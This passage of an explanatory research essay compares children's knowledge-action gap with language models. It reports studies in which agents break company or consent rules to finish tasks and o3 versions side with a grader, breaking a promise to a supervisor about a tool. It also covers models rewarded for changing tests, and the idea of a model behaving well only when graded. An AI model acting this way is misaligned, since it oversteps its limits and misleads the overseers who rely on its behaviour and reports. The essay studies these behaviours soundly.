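Fu and colleagues tested the idea more directly. In the models they examined, responses with longer reasoning broke more instructions. Harder problems could explain this, since they require longer reasoning, but a small model also followed fewer instructions when the researchers made it keep reasoning by inserting the word "Wait."

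They then repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share it solved correctly fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Weak maintenance predicts this improvement in following instructions, but the model still broke at least one instruction on about 40% of the problems, so distance from the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

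Repeating a rule does not always help either. Wang found that putting the decision rule in the prompt did not reliably make poker agents follow it more often than other prompts did. Some agents broke the rule just after writing it out, so it is unlikely to have faded by then.

Training a model to reason can make it worse at following instructions. Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on long examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. Its average math score rose from 13.6% to 32.8%, but the share of problems on which it followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. The extra training was all on math, so other skills may have weakened simply from lack of practice. A developer could avoid some of this by rewarding both math performance and instruction-following.

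Harder tasks make the problem worse. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), reasoning models became less likely to answer in the requested language as tasks got harder, while non-reasoning models stayed fairly stable. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in. Even the best model followed them in fewer than 25% of cases, and the rate fell further on harder tasks.

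### Newer models and agents

The newest models don't consistently have smaller gaps. In the counting study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the highest unaided accuracy of six leading models (43.1%) but also gained the most from a cue (22.1 points).

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a rule. For example, a company might require two signatures for a payment that has only one. When the researchers also pressed the models to keep going until they finished, the models broke rules from company documents in 43.6% of runs. They broke the same rules in only 8.5% of runs when the user had stated them in the request.

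In 87 of 98 violations of document rules that an AI judge examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Copying a rule is easy, so this alone doesn't show much understanding. But the most common reason agents gave for breaking a rule was the user's goal, which suggests that many saw the conflict and gave the rule less weight than the goal. More reasoning about the rule wouldn't necessarily change that.

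Rates for document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so a large gap isn't inevitable in current models. But the models differ in both ability and training, so it's unclear from this comparison which made GLM 5.3 so much better.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in AI agents that arrange care for patients. The agents read the consent guide in 76% of runs but often broke its rules. When the same model repeated a task, the runs that broke a rule took six more steps on average than those that didn't, so the agents weren't taking shortcuts.

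### Spotting a flawed question and answering it anyway

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected more than 15,000 flawed questions, mostly about science. One described a pile with 543 club cards, from which a player had taken 561. The researchers counted how often a model pointed out the flaw under three prompts:

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer and report any problem | Asked whether there is a problem |
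|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |

The last prompt is much easier than the first because it directs the model to look for a problem, as "Where do the trucks go?" directs a child to shape. Also, every question in the test was flawed, so a model that always said there was a problem would have scored 100%. The true gap is probably smaller than the difference between 10.8% and 95.0%.

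Even so, training greatly reduced the gap. Ahn and colleagues used examples from Qwen2.5-72B's own responses to train it to begin each response by choosing whether to check the question or answer it. Afterward, the model pointed out flaws in 67.8% of the test questions without a hint. Its score on a set of hard science questions hardly changed, going from 34.2% to 33.9%.

This is good evidence that a model can improve without getting larger or better at reasoning in general. It is less clear why the training worked. According to the first prediction, the added decision helped by making the model consider whether the question is sound. But the model also practiced on thousands of flawed questions, so it may have learned to recognize that kind of question. In a quarter of its replies to flawed questions, a version trained on GPT-4's responses first chose to answer and then pointed out the flaw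 anyway, so the choice didn't fully control the rest of the reply.

Planning before acting can also make up for a model's small size. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*PaperGuide*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to draft a plan before looking for information in scientific papers. It did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter model on a score that combines accuracy with how few steps the model takes, but that score doesn't measure how faithfully the model followed its plans.

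### Knowledge of a model's own training

A gap between knowledge and action could sometimes make a model safer. Suppose a model can state, when asked, that an automated grader scores its answers during training and that the scores shape its later behavior. It might never use that knowledge when deciding what to do. If it did, it might behave well only when it expected to be graded, which would deceive developers about how it behaves the rest of the time.

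There is a good argument that better reasoning would bring such facts into a model's plans. Planning means working out what affects success, which on a graded task includes the grader. A better reasoner can also see that a fact matters even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect reward-seeking (acting on what a model believes its grader rewards) to grow as models learn more about their own situation.

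But a fact about training matters to a model's plan only if it affects one of the model's aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as aiming for a high reward on the current task. A model whose only aim was to help the user could know the same facts and reason equally well without trying to please the grader. Better reasoning might then help it notice where the grader's preferences differ from the user's, and follow the user's.

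### Siding with the grader

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way around. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated:

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader wants A and users want B − rate of style A when the grader wants B and users want A

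A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap. In other comparisons, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law replaced the users.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

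They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
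| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the striking change is the drop to 9%. It could be quite honest, but mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

### Capacity or reward?

Reinforcement learning may have made o3 a better reasoner while also rewarding it for satisfying a grader, so either could explain the change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests several explanations based on capacity. Early and late versions were about equally good at recalling the grader's preferences when asked directly, so better recall doesn't explain the change. The late version also had a larger grader gap than the early one even when their reasoning was about equally long.

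However, the late version mentioned the facts more often while working, as the capacity argument predicts. On ten of the coding tests, among the responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. When Højmark and colleagues counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the grader gap still grew. But on those ten tests, this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early version's responses, too few to be conclusive.

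The other gaps changed little, which suggests that the model didn't simply get better at acting on anything it had learned. This isn't decisive either, because the early version already leaned toward the grader, at least in the honesty test. If it had no strong preference between, for example, users and a European law, better use of the facts would strengthen its preference for the grader but have little effect on how it chose between users and the law.

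Two other models provide better evidence for the role of reward. Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks where they could earn a reward by changing the tests. For one style choice, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, without making either model larger. But no comparison group had equal training on tests it couldn't change, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from rewarding cheating and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

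Reward probably explains much of the change in o3, and better reasoning may have helped the model act on what it had learned. A single training run can't separate the effects of reward and reasoning. Models also vary in how consistently they act this way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the misbehavior of current AIs "still somewhat incoherent," though it increasingly resembles a general motive to do well in training and tests.

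A model's aims can affect its answers to knowledge questions. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that the leadership favored one style of code and European law favored the other. The model correctly answered 99% of questions about the leadership's preference, but only 31% of those about the law. In 18% of its answers about the law, it recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's. When the researchers trained the same model only on the documents about the law, it answered nearly every question about them correctly.

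### Why models have no equivalent of age

Between ages three and five, a child's brain matures while the child learns new words and practices following instructions. Psychologists can't hold two of these constant while the third changes. Researchers can, at least in principle, change a model's size, reasoning length, training content and reward separately. Li and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models, and Ahn and colleagues changed a model's training without changing its size.

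No single change in a model therefore corresponds to a child getting older. If a new model follows rules better than the last one, the cause could be its size or something its developer started to reward. Training can also widen the gap between stating a rule and following it. A grader that checks only whether a task is finished will reward a model that breaks a rule to finish it, whereas nobody rewards a three-year-old for sorting by color in the shape game.

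Training on one kind of gap may not help with others. In children, training one executive skill has rarely improved the rest. A model that has learned to object to flawed questions might still schedule a patient's care without consent. The know-act study did not test for such transfer.

A more direct experiment would train models of several sizes with two graders, one that rewards finishing a task by any means and one that penalizes breaking a stated rule. Researchers could then test each model with short and long reasoning, using knowledge questions that involve as much conflict as the task. If capacity closes the gap, larger models should follow the rule more often under either grader. If reward matters more, larger models trained with the first grader might find more ways to break the rule.
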